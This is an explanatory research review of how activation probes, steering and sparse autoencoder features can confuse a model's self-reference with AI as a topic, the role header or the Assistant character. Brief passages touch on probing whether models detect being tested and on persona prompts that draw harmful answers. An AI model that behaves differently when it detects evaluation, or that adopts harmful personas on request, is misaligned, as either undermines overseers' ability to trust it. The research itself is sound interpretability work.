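# Separating self-reference from the generic concept of an AI assistant in studies of language model activations

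## What activation studies measure and what counts as self-reference

Activation studies are experiments on the internal numbers that a language model computes while it reads and writes text. Researchers use them to find out how a model represents things such as a language or an emotion, and some look for a representation of the model itself. Suppose a researcher builds a detector that fires whenever a chat model writes "I am an AI", and it also fires when a user pastes a news story about chatbots into the conversation. From these two results alone, the researcher cannot tell whether the detector is picking up the model's representation of itself, which the story may also have activated, or artificial intelligence as a subject.

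### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta). Each layer updates one vector per token, a list of several thousand numbers, using the vectors of earlier tokens. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Because it depends on earlier tokens, the activation for the word "I" in a diary differs from the activation for "I" in a chatbot's reply.

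A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from the model's activations. Researchers run the model on labeled texts, save each activation $h$, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is high for texts with the property and low for the rest. A probe that succeeds on new texts shows that the activation contains information about the property, but not that the model uses it.

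Often researchers skip the fitting and subtract one average from another. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, wanted a direction for pain, meaning a line in activation space that stands for it. They averaged the activations of sentences about pain ($P$) and of control sentences ($C$), and took the difference at each layer $\ell$:

$$v_\ell = \bar{h}_\ell(P) - \bar{h}_\ell(C)$$

Here $\bar{h}_\ell(P)$ is the mean activation at layer $\ell$ over the pain sentences, and $\bar{h}_\ell(C)$ is the mean over the controls. The dot product of $v$ with a new activation gives that activation's position along the direction of $v$. Subtracting the means cancels what the two groups share and keeps every difference between them. The two groups together are the contrast set, and an unwanted difference that could explain the result is a confound. If one group held chatbots' descriptions of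 themselves and the other held recipes, $v$ would mix self-reference with AI as a topic and much else. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore chose controls that each share something with pain, such as fear or bodily sensation. They also removed from $v$ the main directions along which the control sentences varied among themselves.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. Researchers don't choose the features beforehand but label them after training by looking at the texts that activate them, so each label is a guess from examples. When Tagliabue and colleagues checked features labelled "pain and suffering" in three models, many turned out to encode something else. The same caution applies to the features that *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) groups under Claude 3 Sonnet's "representation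 of self", many of which relate to dialogue or chatbots.

Steering tests cause and effect by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs and observing what the model writes. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, used it to study the disclaimers that chat models attach to answers about themselves, such as "I'm just an AI". The direction was the mean activation when a model disclaims minus the mean when it does not, at a middle layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding twice this direction raised the share of answers with a disclaimer from 52% to 70%, and subtracting it cut the share to 25%. A random direction of the same length had little effect. In Qwen 2.5 7B, though, the random direction lowered the disclaimer rate by 25 points, while subtracting the disclaimer direction lowered it by only ten, and Maczan has no confirmed explanation. Even in Llama,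 the result shows only that the direction controls a way of talking, which could come from a representation of self or from a phrase the model learned through repetition in training.

### The Assistant and the chat template

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of books, web pages and code. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions and to speak by default as one character, the Assistant. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) compare the model to a novelist writing a character. Post-training uses far less text than the training before it. In OLMo 2, whose developers published every stage of training, the first step of post-training used about 0.6 billion tokens of example dialogues, after four trillion tokens of ordinary text, according to Šekrst (2026) in *Who Put the I in AI?*.

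In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) located the Assistant character in model activations by taking the mean activation of models answering as the default Assistant and subtracting the mean over a wide range of other roles, from consultants to ghosts. Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to identify as someone or something else. In the one model with a public base version, roles differed along nearly the same main dimensions before post-training as after it, so some of the material for the character already existed.

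The chat template is the fixed format that turns a conversation into the single sequence of tokens the network receives. Suppose the developer's instruction is "Answer briefly" and the user asks "What are you?" The template puts the instruction between markers that open and close a system message, then puts the question between markers that open and close the user's turn. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there, writing, for instance, "I am an AI assistant." The opening markers, called role headers, are the template's only record of who wrote what, and developers can put any text after any of them.

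### What the detector could be tracking

At least eight different properties could make a detector for "being an AI" fire. For each property, the table gives a sentence and the behaviour expected of a representation that tracked only that property.

| Property | Example | What the representation would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a topic | "Regulators have opened an inquiry into three chatbot makers." | Respond to any text about AI, whoever wrote it |
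| Assistants as a kind (the generic assistant concept) | "AI assistants sometimes refuse a request." | Respond to any assistant, including rivals and fictional ones, and less to a chess engine |
| The assistant role header | "Paris is the capital of France," in an assistant message | Change when the header changes and the words stay the same |
| First-person grammar | "I missed the last train home." | Respond to "I" and "my" in anyone's mouth |
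| The current speaker | "I'm worried about my exam," in a user message | Follow whoever has the turn, here the user |
| The Assistant character | "I'd be glad to help you plan that trip!" | Respond to the character's manner and traits, even inside a story |
| Text the model produced | "The harbour lay grey at dawn," which the model wrote yesterday and a user pastes in today | Separate the model's own output from similar text by others, whatever the header |
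| This model as distinct from others | "I am the copy answering you, and the other copy is answering someone else." | Separate this system from others that fit the same general description |

When a deployed model answers "I am an AI assistant", all eight are present. The pasted news story has only the first and probably the second. This makes the story a useful comparison, because a detector that fires as strongly on it as on the model's own statement does not require the other six.

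In practice, contrast sets often leave several explanations possible. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found a sparse autoencoder feature in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing phrases such as "As a language model, I" with phrases such as "I felt the cold". The word "I" occurs in both, so first-person grammar is a poor explanation of the feature. The topic of AI, assistants in general and the Assistant character all remain good explanations.

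The properties occur together because of training. Šekrst counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in training texts and found no instances in the Pile, a large collection that predates most chatbot transcripts. The phrase occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens in the web-era collection Dolma and well over 2,000 times per billion in OLMo 2's example dialogues. Šekrst also measured the ratio of continuations in which an AI speaks of itself to those that mention an AI in the third person. The ratio was 0.065 for the OLMo 2 base model and 1.95 after post-training. About three quarters of the base model's first-person cases came from prompts that asked for a story about a chatbot. A base model can thus write about AI as a topic but rarely write as an AI. Comparing it with its post-trained version does not isolate self-reference, however, because post-training introduces the role header, the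 Assistant and the first-person AI sentence together.

A difference that depends only on the role header can still single out the model's own side of the conversation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, call such a mark a self-index. The term "this model" is also ambiguous. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, asked five models whether an identical deployment running elsewhere was the model itself. Fewer than 1% of the answers were yes. After fine-tuning on statements that the model is its weights, 70% were yes, and after fine-tuning on statements that it is one running process, none were. Researchers who claim to have found "the model itself" therefore have to specify whether they mean the weights or a running process.

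### Describing oneself and referring to oneself

A detector that passed every test so far, and responded only to this model and never to rival models, could still fall short of self-reference, for a reason philosophers worked out in the human case. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) recalls following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Then Perry realised that the sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and that belief was true and about him, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

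If we write the new belief without "I", as "John Perry is making a mess", it doesn't explain why he stops unless he also believes "I am John Perry", which brings back the "I". Any other description has the same problem. A belief can also be about the right man and still not make him stop. In Perry's variant, he sees his own reflection in a mirror at the end of the aisle, takes it for the shopper he is chasing and says, correctly, "He is making a mess." He would speed up to catch the man. A model that reads its own earlier answers under another chatbot's name is in much the same position.

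Perry's solution separates what someone believes from the state they are in when they believe it. Everyone ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state, which leads each of them to check their own cart, even though their beliefs are about different people. Anyone can believe of Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in that state.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds, so believing one narrows down which world one lives in. The gods already know which world they live in, so they have no propositions left to learn, but each is still unable to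 ascribe the right property to himself, such as living on the tallest mountain. Lewis called beliefs that ascribe a property to oneself *de se*, "about oneself", and argued that all beliefs are of this kind. A language model could be in a similar position to one of these gods. Its training text may contain its own name, developer and size, and it could represent all these facts about a model without representing that it is that model.

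According to Ninan's *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, the received view is that such beliefs challenge standard theories of attitudes, though some philosophers are sceptical. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, still defends the claim in the sense he first intended. Lewis's account also leaves self-ascription largely unexplained, which makes it harder to look for in a network. Perry's account is more useful to experimenters because it identifies the state by what it leads a person to do.

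A representation in the activations that describes the model only has to carry information that is true of the model, and it can be just as active when a stranger writes the same thing in a news story. For self-reference, the activation must change depending on whether the thing described is the system producing the text, even when the description stays the same, and that change must affect what the model does next. A state that is active for every "I" is not enough, because the network also processes the user's messages, where "I" refers to the user.

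A model can take in information without keeping track of whose it is. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) gave two copies of one model private cards about choosing a delivery service, each assigning its holder a priority. One copy then read the other's stored internal state directly, laid over its own at the same token positions. In every answer, it reported a surcharge that appeared only on its partner's card. When asked which priority it had received at the start, it named the partner's in about 49% of answers, in both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, although the partner's card named its owner. It never made this mistake without the link or when the partner's thoughts arrived as a signed message. The study used two small models and an unusual way of connecting copies, so the result is weak evidence of how often an ordinary chat model makes this kind of mistake.

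*Slot Machines* (2026) used probes to study how models store the traits of people and things mentioned in ordinary conversations. Traits that the assistant or the user claimed for themselves were stored in the same places as the traits of third parties, with no detectable shift. This is evidence against a special store for facts about oneself in the models tested, though some other part of the activation could still mark one of the parties as "me".

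### What depends on the distinction

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides it into five levels, the lowest of which is that a system can identify itself as an AI. A detector of AI as a topic would not establish even that level. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) criticises studies in this area for not separating memorisation and consistent behaviour from true self-modelling. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer because it learned the sentence in training, without consulting anything about its own workings.

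In model welfare research, this distinction determines whose state is being studied. Tagliabue and colleagues require a pain representation to present the pain as happening now and "to me", because a model must also represent pain when it reads about a stranger's broken leg. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, interviews its models before retiring them and records the preferences they state. Šekrst argues that such statements are evidence about a model's inner states only if their "I" refers to the system that produced them and they depend on the states they report.

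## How the choice of contrast texts decides what a probe learns

A mean difference includes everything that differs between its two groups of texts. Comparing chatbots' statements about themselves with ordinary user messages therefore mixes any representation of self with the topic of AI, the use of the first person and the role header. A simple model of activations shows how large these other components can be.

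### A worked example with invented numbers

Assume that each activation is a sum of parts, and that each part is either present or absent:

$$h = b + t\,T + p\,P + r\,R + (t\,p\,r)\,S$$

The vector $b$ is common to all texts. $T$ is the topic part, present when the text is about AI ($t=1$, otherwise 0). $P$ is the person part, present when the text is in the first person, and $R$ is the role part, present when the text is in an Assistant message rather than a User message. $S$ is present only when all three conditions hold, as when the assistant writes "I am an AI", so it is the only part that could represent self-reference. In this example, $T$, $P$, $R$ and $S$ are at right angles to one another and have invented lengths of 3, 2, 4 and 1.

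The naive contrast takes first-person statements about AI in Assistant messages and subtracts third-person texts about other subjects in User messages. The common part cancels, which leaves $d = T + P + R + S$. Because the parts are at right angles, their squared lengths add up:

$$|d|^2 = 9 + 4 + 16 + 1 = 30$$

The self-specific part is 1/30 of this, while the role part alone is more than half.

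To use $d$ as a probe, the researcher measures each text's position along it, relative to $b$. The User group is at 0 and the Assistant group is at $30/\sqrt{30} \approx 5.48$, so a threshold halfway between them, at about 2.74, separates the two groups perfectly. A third-person text about chatbots in an Assistant message contains $T$ and $R$, so it lies at $25/\sqrt{30} \approx 4.56$, and the probe classifies it as "self" although it contains no self-reference. Even "Paris is the capital of France" lies above the threshold, at 2.92, if it is in an Assistant message. With these lengths, the probe detects only the role header. Its accuracy on the two training groups is no evidence that it detects self-reference, because it would separate them equally well if $S$ did not exist.

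### Crossing topic, person and role

The remedy is to vary each property independently. Three yes-or-no properties give eight combinations, and four sentences cover all eight if each sentence appears once under each of the two role headers.

| Topic | Person | Message | Example text | Parts present | Position on the naive direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | First | Assistant | "I am an AI and work nights." | $T, P, R, S$ | 5.48 |
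| AI | First | User | "I am an AI and work nights." | $T, P$ | 2.37 |
| AI | Third | Assistant | "Robin is an AI and works nights." | $T, R$ | 4.56 |
| AI | Third | User | "Robin is an AI and works nights." | $T$ | 1.64 |
| Other | First | Assistant | "I am a nurse and work nights." | $P, R$ | 3.65 |
| Other | First | User | "I am a nurse and work nights." | $P$ | 0.73 |
| Other | Third | Assistant | "Robin is a nurse and works nights." | $R$ | 2.92 |
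| Other | Third | User | "Robin is a nurse and works nights." | none | 0 |

Researchers can easily leave out texts in which the user says "I am an AI", because few real users say it. Without these texts, they cannot tell whether a probe responds to the sentence itself or to the assistant saying it.

Write $\bar{h}_{110}$ for the mean activation of texts that are about AI (1), in the first person (1) and not in an Assistant message (0), and likewise for the other groups. An alternating sum of the eight means then isolates the three-way part:

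$$\bar{h}_{111} - \bar{h}_{110} - \bar{h}_{101} - \bar{h}_{011} + \bar{h}_{100} + \bar{h}_{010} + \bar{h}_{001} - \bar{h}_{000} = S$$

The topic part occurs in four of the eight means, twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus, so it cancels. The person and role parts cancel in the same way, as would any part that needs only two of the properties, such as one for first-person talk about AI under either header. However, a sum of eight means has four times the variance of a difference between two, so each group needs four times as many texts for the same precision. In a space of several thousand dimensions, chance alone also gives the sum some length, so the researcher has to compare the sum's actual length with the lengths obtained after shuffling the labels.

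A result that exceeds the shuffled-label results can still mislead, because the effects of the three properties don't always add up in a network. For example, one number in the activation might jump from 0 to 1 when any of the three properties is present, and then rise no further. Its alternating sum is $1-1-1-1+1+1+1-0 = 1$. A number that is 1 only when all three properties are present also gives 1. The first number has nothing to do with self-reference, and you have to check each of the eight means to tell them apart. Real layers contain many functions that level off or cut off in this way. They also rescale their input to a standard size, so parts that add up before the rescaling no longer do so after it.

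The texts can also produce a three-way part. An assistant that says it is a nurse is either wrong or playing a role, and users rarely claim to be an AI, so the sum may partly reflect how expected each text is. Even if $S$ is real, it could represent the Assistant character instead of the model that plays it.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a smaller crossed design to study a related question, whether a model represents that someone is testing it. Studies of this question usually contrast benchmark questions with ordinary chat requests, which differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova added chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue test, which look like ordinary conversation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the usual two groups classified 94.5% of the rewritten chat requests as tests, but none of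 the lines from the dialogue test. Matching the lengths of the training texts did not prevent this. Rewriting the requests in formal academic language but keeping their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than tone.

A second probe, trained on all four groups, misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised every conversational test item. But all the non-test texts came from one collection of chat logs, in original or rewritten form, so the probe may have learned what people in that collection tend to ask about, a third property that the design did not vary independently.

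### Checks on the probe and the direction

A crossed design covers only the properties that the researcher thought of, so other checks, such as minimal pairs, remain useful. A minimal pair is two texts that differ in a single respect. Sofroniew and colleagues took a user's message about taking Tylenol for back pain and changed only the dose, from safe to dangerous. Their emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to the change, and vocabulary and sentence structure cannot explain that response. A pair can be perfect when only the role header differs, and researchers have trained role probes on identical text under different headers. Replacing "I" with "Robin" gives a less exact pair because it also introduces a new person.

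Testing on wording that did not occur in training rules out a probe that has memorised phrases such as "as an AI". Running a simple word counter on the same texts also helps. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting 500 concepts in text using activations from two Gemma models. The mean difference scored 0.942, meaning that a random text with the concept ranked above a random text without it about 94% of the time. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, even though the test included texts that used a related word in a different sense. A self-reference probe that barely beats a word counter is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond a difference in vocabulary.

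A high score can also come from the probe itself, since a flexible classifier can learn almost any labelling from a long enough vector. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. The probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and used that label in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its slightly higher accuracy is weaker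 evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method's assumption that only the probe can have learned the random labels. A prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on a random part-of-speech task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. An activation normally contains the identity of the word, and a probe needs only that to look up a fixed label.

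A more serious limit for self-reference is that a probe that reads only the role header can have excellent selectivity, because random labels for words do not test for the header. The control has to target the suspected confound. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by reading position alone. One control therefore gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control. The equivalent for self-reference is to shuffle "self" and "not self" among texts with the same role header. In the naive contrast, this shuffle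 changes no labels because all texts with a given header already have the same one, which reveals the confound.

For steering, the equivalent control is a random direction. Any large enough change to a model's activations disturbs the model, and in Maczan's tests on Qwen 2.5 7B, a random direction reduced AI disclaimers more than the disclaimer direction did. Researchers usually give the random direction the same length, but two directions of equal length can disturb a model to different degrees. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) matched directions by their side effect, the average change in the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences. They steered three models toward "unknown" on questions where the models had given unstable wrong answers. The share of these questions that the models declined to answer rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage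 points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for random directions with the same side effect. This control rules out general disturbance as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out a confound, because the part of a naive direction that represents the assistant role is not random.

Researchers can also remove confounds from the direction itself by projecting out variance found in control texts. Sofroniew and colleagues recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the main directions of variation, which covered up to half of the total variance, and removed these from the emotion directions. They expect that some confounds remain, and their main findings held without this step. The step matters much more when a confound is strong. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) introduced a strong confound by taking about 90% of their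 training texts from a single topic. The direction for a concept, computed as its mean minus the average over all concepts, then had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so roughly 72% of its squared length lay along the topic direction. Its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and removing the topic direction raised it to 0.583.

In that experiment the researchers knew which direction to delete, but projection based on control texts removes only what varies among those texts. If all of them are User messages, the role header does not vary and stays in the learned direction. The choice of controls affects other concepts too. For example, the pain direction of Tagliabue and colleagues changes with the baseline they subtract. Projection can also remove too much. In the invented example the parts are at right angles, but if the self-specific part of a real activation overlaps with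 the role part, deleting the role part also shortens the self-specific part.

### Directions that survive a change of context

If a direction represents a property rather than the format of the training texts, it should also work in other formats. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how badly ordinary directions can fail this test. In one experiment, they looked for a direction in GPT-2 that represents whether a subject is singular or plural. In the training texts, 95% of singular subjects stood alone, as in "The grandfather", and 95% of plural subjects came with a relative clause, as in "The grandfathers that the father visits". The mean-difference direction classified 93.3% of test phrases correctly when they followed the same pattern. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when the clause was equally common in both groups, and to 6.0% when the pattern was reversed.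 A probe that responded only to the clause would have scored 95%, 50% and 5%, so the direction's classifications depended almost entirely on the clause.

The paper's own method, CARE, fits one direction shared by all contexts and, at right angles to it, a separate correction for each context. The researcher has to label the contexts in advance, here as phrases with and without a clause. The shared direction scored 99.4%, 90.9% and 84.5% on the same three tests. In Gemma 2B, a shared direction trained to separate harmful from harmless requests on one dataset correctly classified 79.7% of requests in another, against 66.5% for the best rival method. But for harmful requests in Qwen 2.5 7B, reversing the pattern cut the shared direction's accuracy to 44.5% at one layer and 51.5% at another, about as good as guessing.

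Some of these failures may come from the model rather than the training texts, since a network can represent the same property differently in different contexts. CARE's corrections are meant to capture such differences. In the search for self-reference, the contexts could be Assistant and User messages. CARE would still need training texts in which a user says "I am an AI", because without them researchers could not tell from the data whether the direction depends on the header.

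### Properties that a model represents but does not use

Passing all of these tests does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced a direct test, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), that removes the direction a probe has found and measures how much the model's performance changes. They found that removal can have little effect even when the probe is highly accurate. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), linear methods recovered relations between broader and narrower concepts from all four models, but in Qwen3 14B the same directions gave only weak control over which words the model predicted.

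In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects truth in Gemma 2 9B. They ranked the model's sparse autoencoder features once by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features near the top of both rankings flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap was narrower on held-out statements, where removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

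The probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as the shared features did. A researcher who removes a supposed self direction and checks only whether a probe for self-reference stops responding may therefore learn little about the model's behaviour.

### Directions that detect and directions that steer

Even when a property affects behaviour, the direction that best detects it may differ from the direction that best changes it. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, the mean difference and a trained linear probe were about equally good detectors, scoring 0.942 and 0.940. As steering directions, they scored 0.239 and 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2.

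A good probe can be a poor direction for steering because it has to cancel noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one coordinate of the activation rises by 1 when a text is self-referential, but also varies with the length of the message. A second coordinate varies with length by the same amount and depends on nothing else. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel the effect of length. Steering along the probe's direction therefore also lowers the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with self-reference. Steering along the mean difference changes only the first coordinate.

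Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ is the mean difference, $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the formula corrects strongly for this variation, as a good probe does. When $\lambda$ is very large, the correction vanishes and only the mean difference remains. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best steering direction was always closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. Across ten layers of each model, this held in 59 of 60 cases. The best probes scored between 0.96 and 0.98 as detectors, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference at the same level of side effects,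 but for sentiment it steered about as well.

Directions found for detection often also steer a model. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used directions from classifiers to make models answer in Mandarin instead of English, or write JavaScript instead of Python. In the programming test, these directions worked better than the mean difference. Beaglehole and colleagues call the steering result surprising, because adding a direction that distinguishes two languages need not make a model translate between them. If steering with a probe's weights fails, the model may still use the property, so the researcher should try the mean difference before concluding that it doesn't.

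The mean difference has the opposite weakness, since it contains every confound in the contrast set. In the study by Karlekar and colleagues, the mean-difference direction in GPT-2 classified only 6.0% of phrases correctly, yet it was the best of their directions for changing the verb. On the same reversed test, steering with it made the verb form of the opposite number about three times as likely as the original form. With the shared direction, which classified far better, the original form remained about eleven times as likely as the opposite one. Evidently the mean difference contained both grammatical number and the clause, and the clause made it a poor classifier without preventing it from changing the verb.

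Successful steering therefore does not prove that a contrast set was clean. In the first invented example, a researcher who steers with $d$ adds the topic, person and role parts along with $S$, and any of these parts could make a model write about itself as an AI. To find out which part is responsible, the researcher can steer separately with the alternating-sum, topic, person and role directions, at strengths that produce equal side effects, and compare the model's answers.

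## Features that respond to AI topics and to assistants as characters

Researchers choose topic, person and role in advance and vary them. With a sparse autoencoder, they can instead collect features first and then see which ones become active when a conversation turns to the model itself. *Scaling Monosemanticity* did this for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Every feature it listed also responds to ordinary text about other people, machines or fictional characters, which shows how hard it is to tell self-reference from generic concepts.

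### Questions to Claude about itself

The researchers trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest with about a million features. The training texts resembled Claude's pretraining data and included no conversations in Claude's chat format. They then used that format to ask Claude four questions: "What is it like to be you?", "What's going on in your head?", "How are you doing?" and "How do you feel?" As a control, they asked what the weather was today. They kept the features most active across the four questions and dropped any that were also active on the weather question.

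Twelve features remained. The table gives eight of them, each with a possible reason for its activity.

| Ordinary text that activates the feature | Why the questions might activate it |
|---|---|
| Someone answers "I'm fine" without meaning it | People often answer "How are you doing?" this way |
| Ghosts, souls and angels | "What's going on in your head?" concerns a mind that nobody can see |
| An AI becomes self-aware and threatens humanity | In fiction, people ask such machines how they feel |
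| Being trapped, for example in a bottle | Stories often put a mind inside a machine |
| Statements that machines lack consciousness or emotions | Chatbots often give this answer |
| "I", "me" and other words for the speaker | The answer will be in the first person |
| Employees doing a service job | Claude is about to serve a user |
| Characters who realise that they are fictional | The questions ask a character about its own nature |

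The other four respond to androids, to robots called "he" or "she", to quoted speech and to negation.

The reasons on the right are untested, but none of them requires Claude to represent itself. Suppose a scientist in a novel asks a captive robot how it feels. To predict the reply, a network needs concepts of robots, feelings, captivity and first-person speech, even though the robot is not the network. When a user asks Claude the same question, answering it takes much the same concepts, so a feature that helps with the answer can be about robots in general even though the question is about Claude.

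The weather question is a weak control because it differs from the other four in several ways. It doesn't address anyone as "you", and it mentions neither a mind nor a feeling. A closer control would be "How is your sister feeling?", which asks about someone else's feelings, or "What is it like to be Alexa?", which asks about a different AI. A feature that stayed active on the Alexa question would be a feature for AI systems, whatever its label.

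The list also ranks features by activity, and a very active feature may have little effect on the output. In another experiment in the same paper, Claude had to name the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal changed the answer most. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, had one of the five largest effects but ranked 70th by activity. The ghost feature could therefore rank near the top of the list for questions about Claude without affecting Claude's answer.

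### The feature for assistants in dialogue

*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports a test of the effect of one related feature, which was active on a wide variety of prompts in the chat format. In the paper's examples of ordinary text, the feature activates on lines from a job interview, a non-player character in a game, a talk-show host and a secretary, and on the word "assistant" in a story. A neighbouring feature responds to exchanges with chatbots such as Alexa. The researchers concluded that the first feature represents dialogue and the notion of an assistant, and speculated that it plays an important role in Claude's assistant persona.

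To test this, they clamped the feature, holding it at minus two times its highest observed activation while the model ran. Asked "Who are you?", Claude normally answered that it was an artificial intelligence created by Anthropic. With the feature clamped, it answered, "I am a person who is here to help you."

The clamped answer is still in the first person and still offers help, but the speaker now describes itself as a person instead of an AI. This fits a feature that supplies the content "AI assistant" for whoever is speaking. If the feature instead enabled the model to refer to itself, reversing it should have had a different effect, such as making Claude answer about the user or a third party. But one answer at one extreme clamping strength is weak evidence for either interpretation.

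The researchers cautioned that activity in a feature for dangerous AI does not imply that the model has malicious goals, and that activity in features for consciousness does not imply that the model is conscious. Claude might use a feature for emotions when telling a user that it has none, or a feature for harmful AI when explaining that its training made it harmless. The researchers described the results as evidence about the concepts from which the model builds its AI assistant character, which is a weaker claim than saying they had found the model's representation of itself.

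The list also doesn't show that Claude lacks a more specific feature. The researchers thought it quite likely that the model had orders of magnitude more features than they had found. Their training texts contained no chats with Claude, so they were unlikely to find a feature that is active only when Claude is responding as itself.

### How researchers found the Assistant Axis

A sparse autoencoder breaks the Assistant into many small parts. Lu and colleagues instead treated it as one character among several hundred and asked where it lies among them. They wrote instructions for 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive, and had three open models answer the same 240 questions in each role, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Another model judged from each answer whether the answering model had taken on the role fully, partly while still calling itself an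 AI, or not at all.

For each role, they averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the accepted answers. This gave 377 to 463 vectors per model, because a role could have one vector for full role-play and another for partial role-play. They also averaged the activations of answers given as the default Assistant, with either no instruction or one such as "Respond as yourself".

The study then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The first component had characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other, and the roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 across the three models. The default Assistant lay close to one end of this component. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are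 at 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from the nearer end, compared with at least 0.27 on each of the next nine components.

The Assistant Axis itself is a mean difference that points in nearly the same direction as this component:

$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar{h}_i$$

$\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the mean activation of the default Assistant, and $\bar{h}_i$ is the mean activation when the model fully plays role $i$. At the middle layer, the cosine between $a$ and the first component was above 0.71 in every model.

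To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles that models usually play while still identifying as an AI. When Qwen 3 32B was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally gave its real name and developer. When steered away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. With the same steering, Gemma 2 27B tended to adopt non-human identities, and Llama 3.3 70B adopted human and non-human ones equally often. Steering toward the Assistant end significantly reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign the model a harmful persona. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time.

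### Why the axis does not measure self-reference

In its summary of the research, Anthropic describes the main component as capturing how "Assistant-like" a persona is. This is a property of a character, and a model can represent it equally well for characters other than itself. The roles most similar to the default Assistant are human occupations or skills. The generalist was among the five closest in all three models, and the interpreter and the synthesizer were among the five closest in two. If the component represented the model as itself, there would be no reason to expect a human interpreter to rank near the top.

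The contrast set also mixes several properties. Lu and colleagues counted an answer as full role-play only if it did not mention being an AI, while the default Assistant was free to mention it, so some of the difference may come from AI as a topic. The role-played answers also contain invented biographies and theatrical speech, so some may come from fiction as a style of writing.

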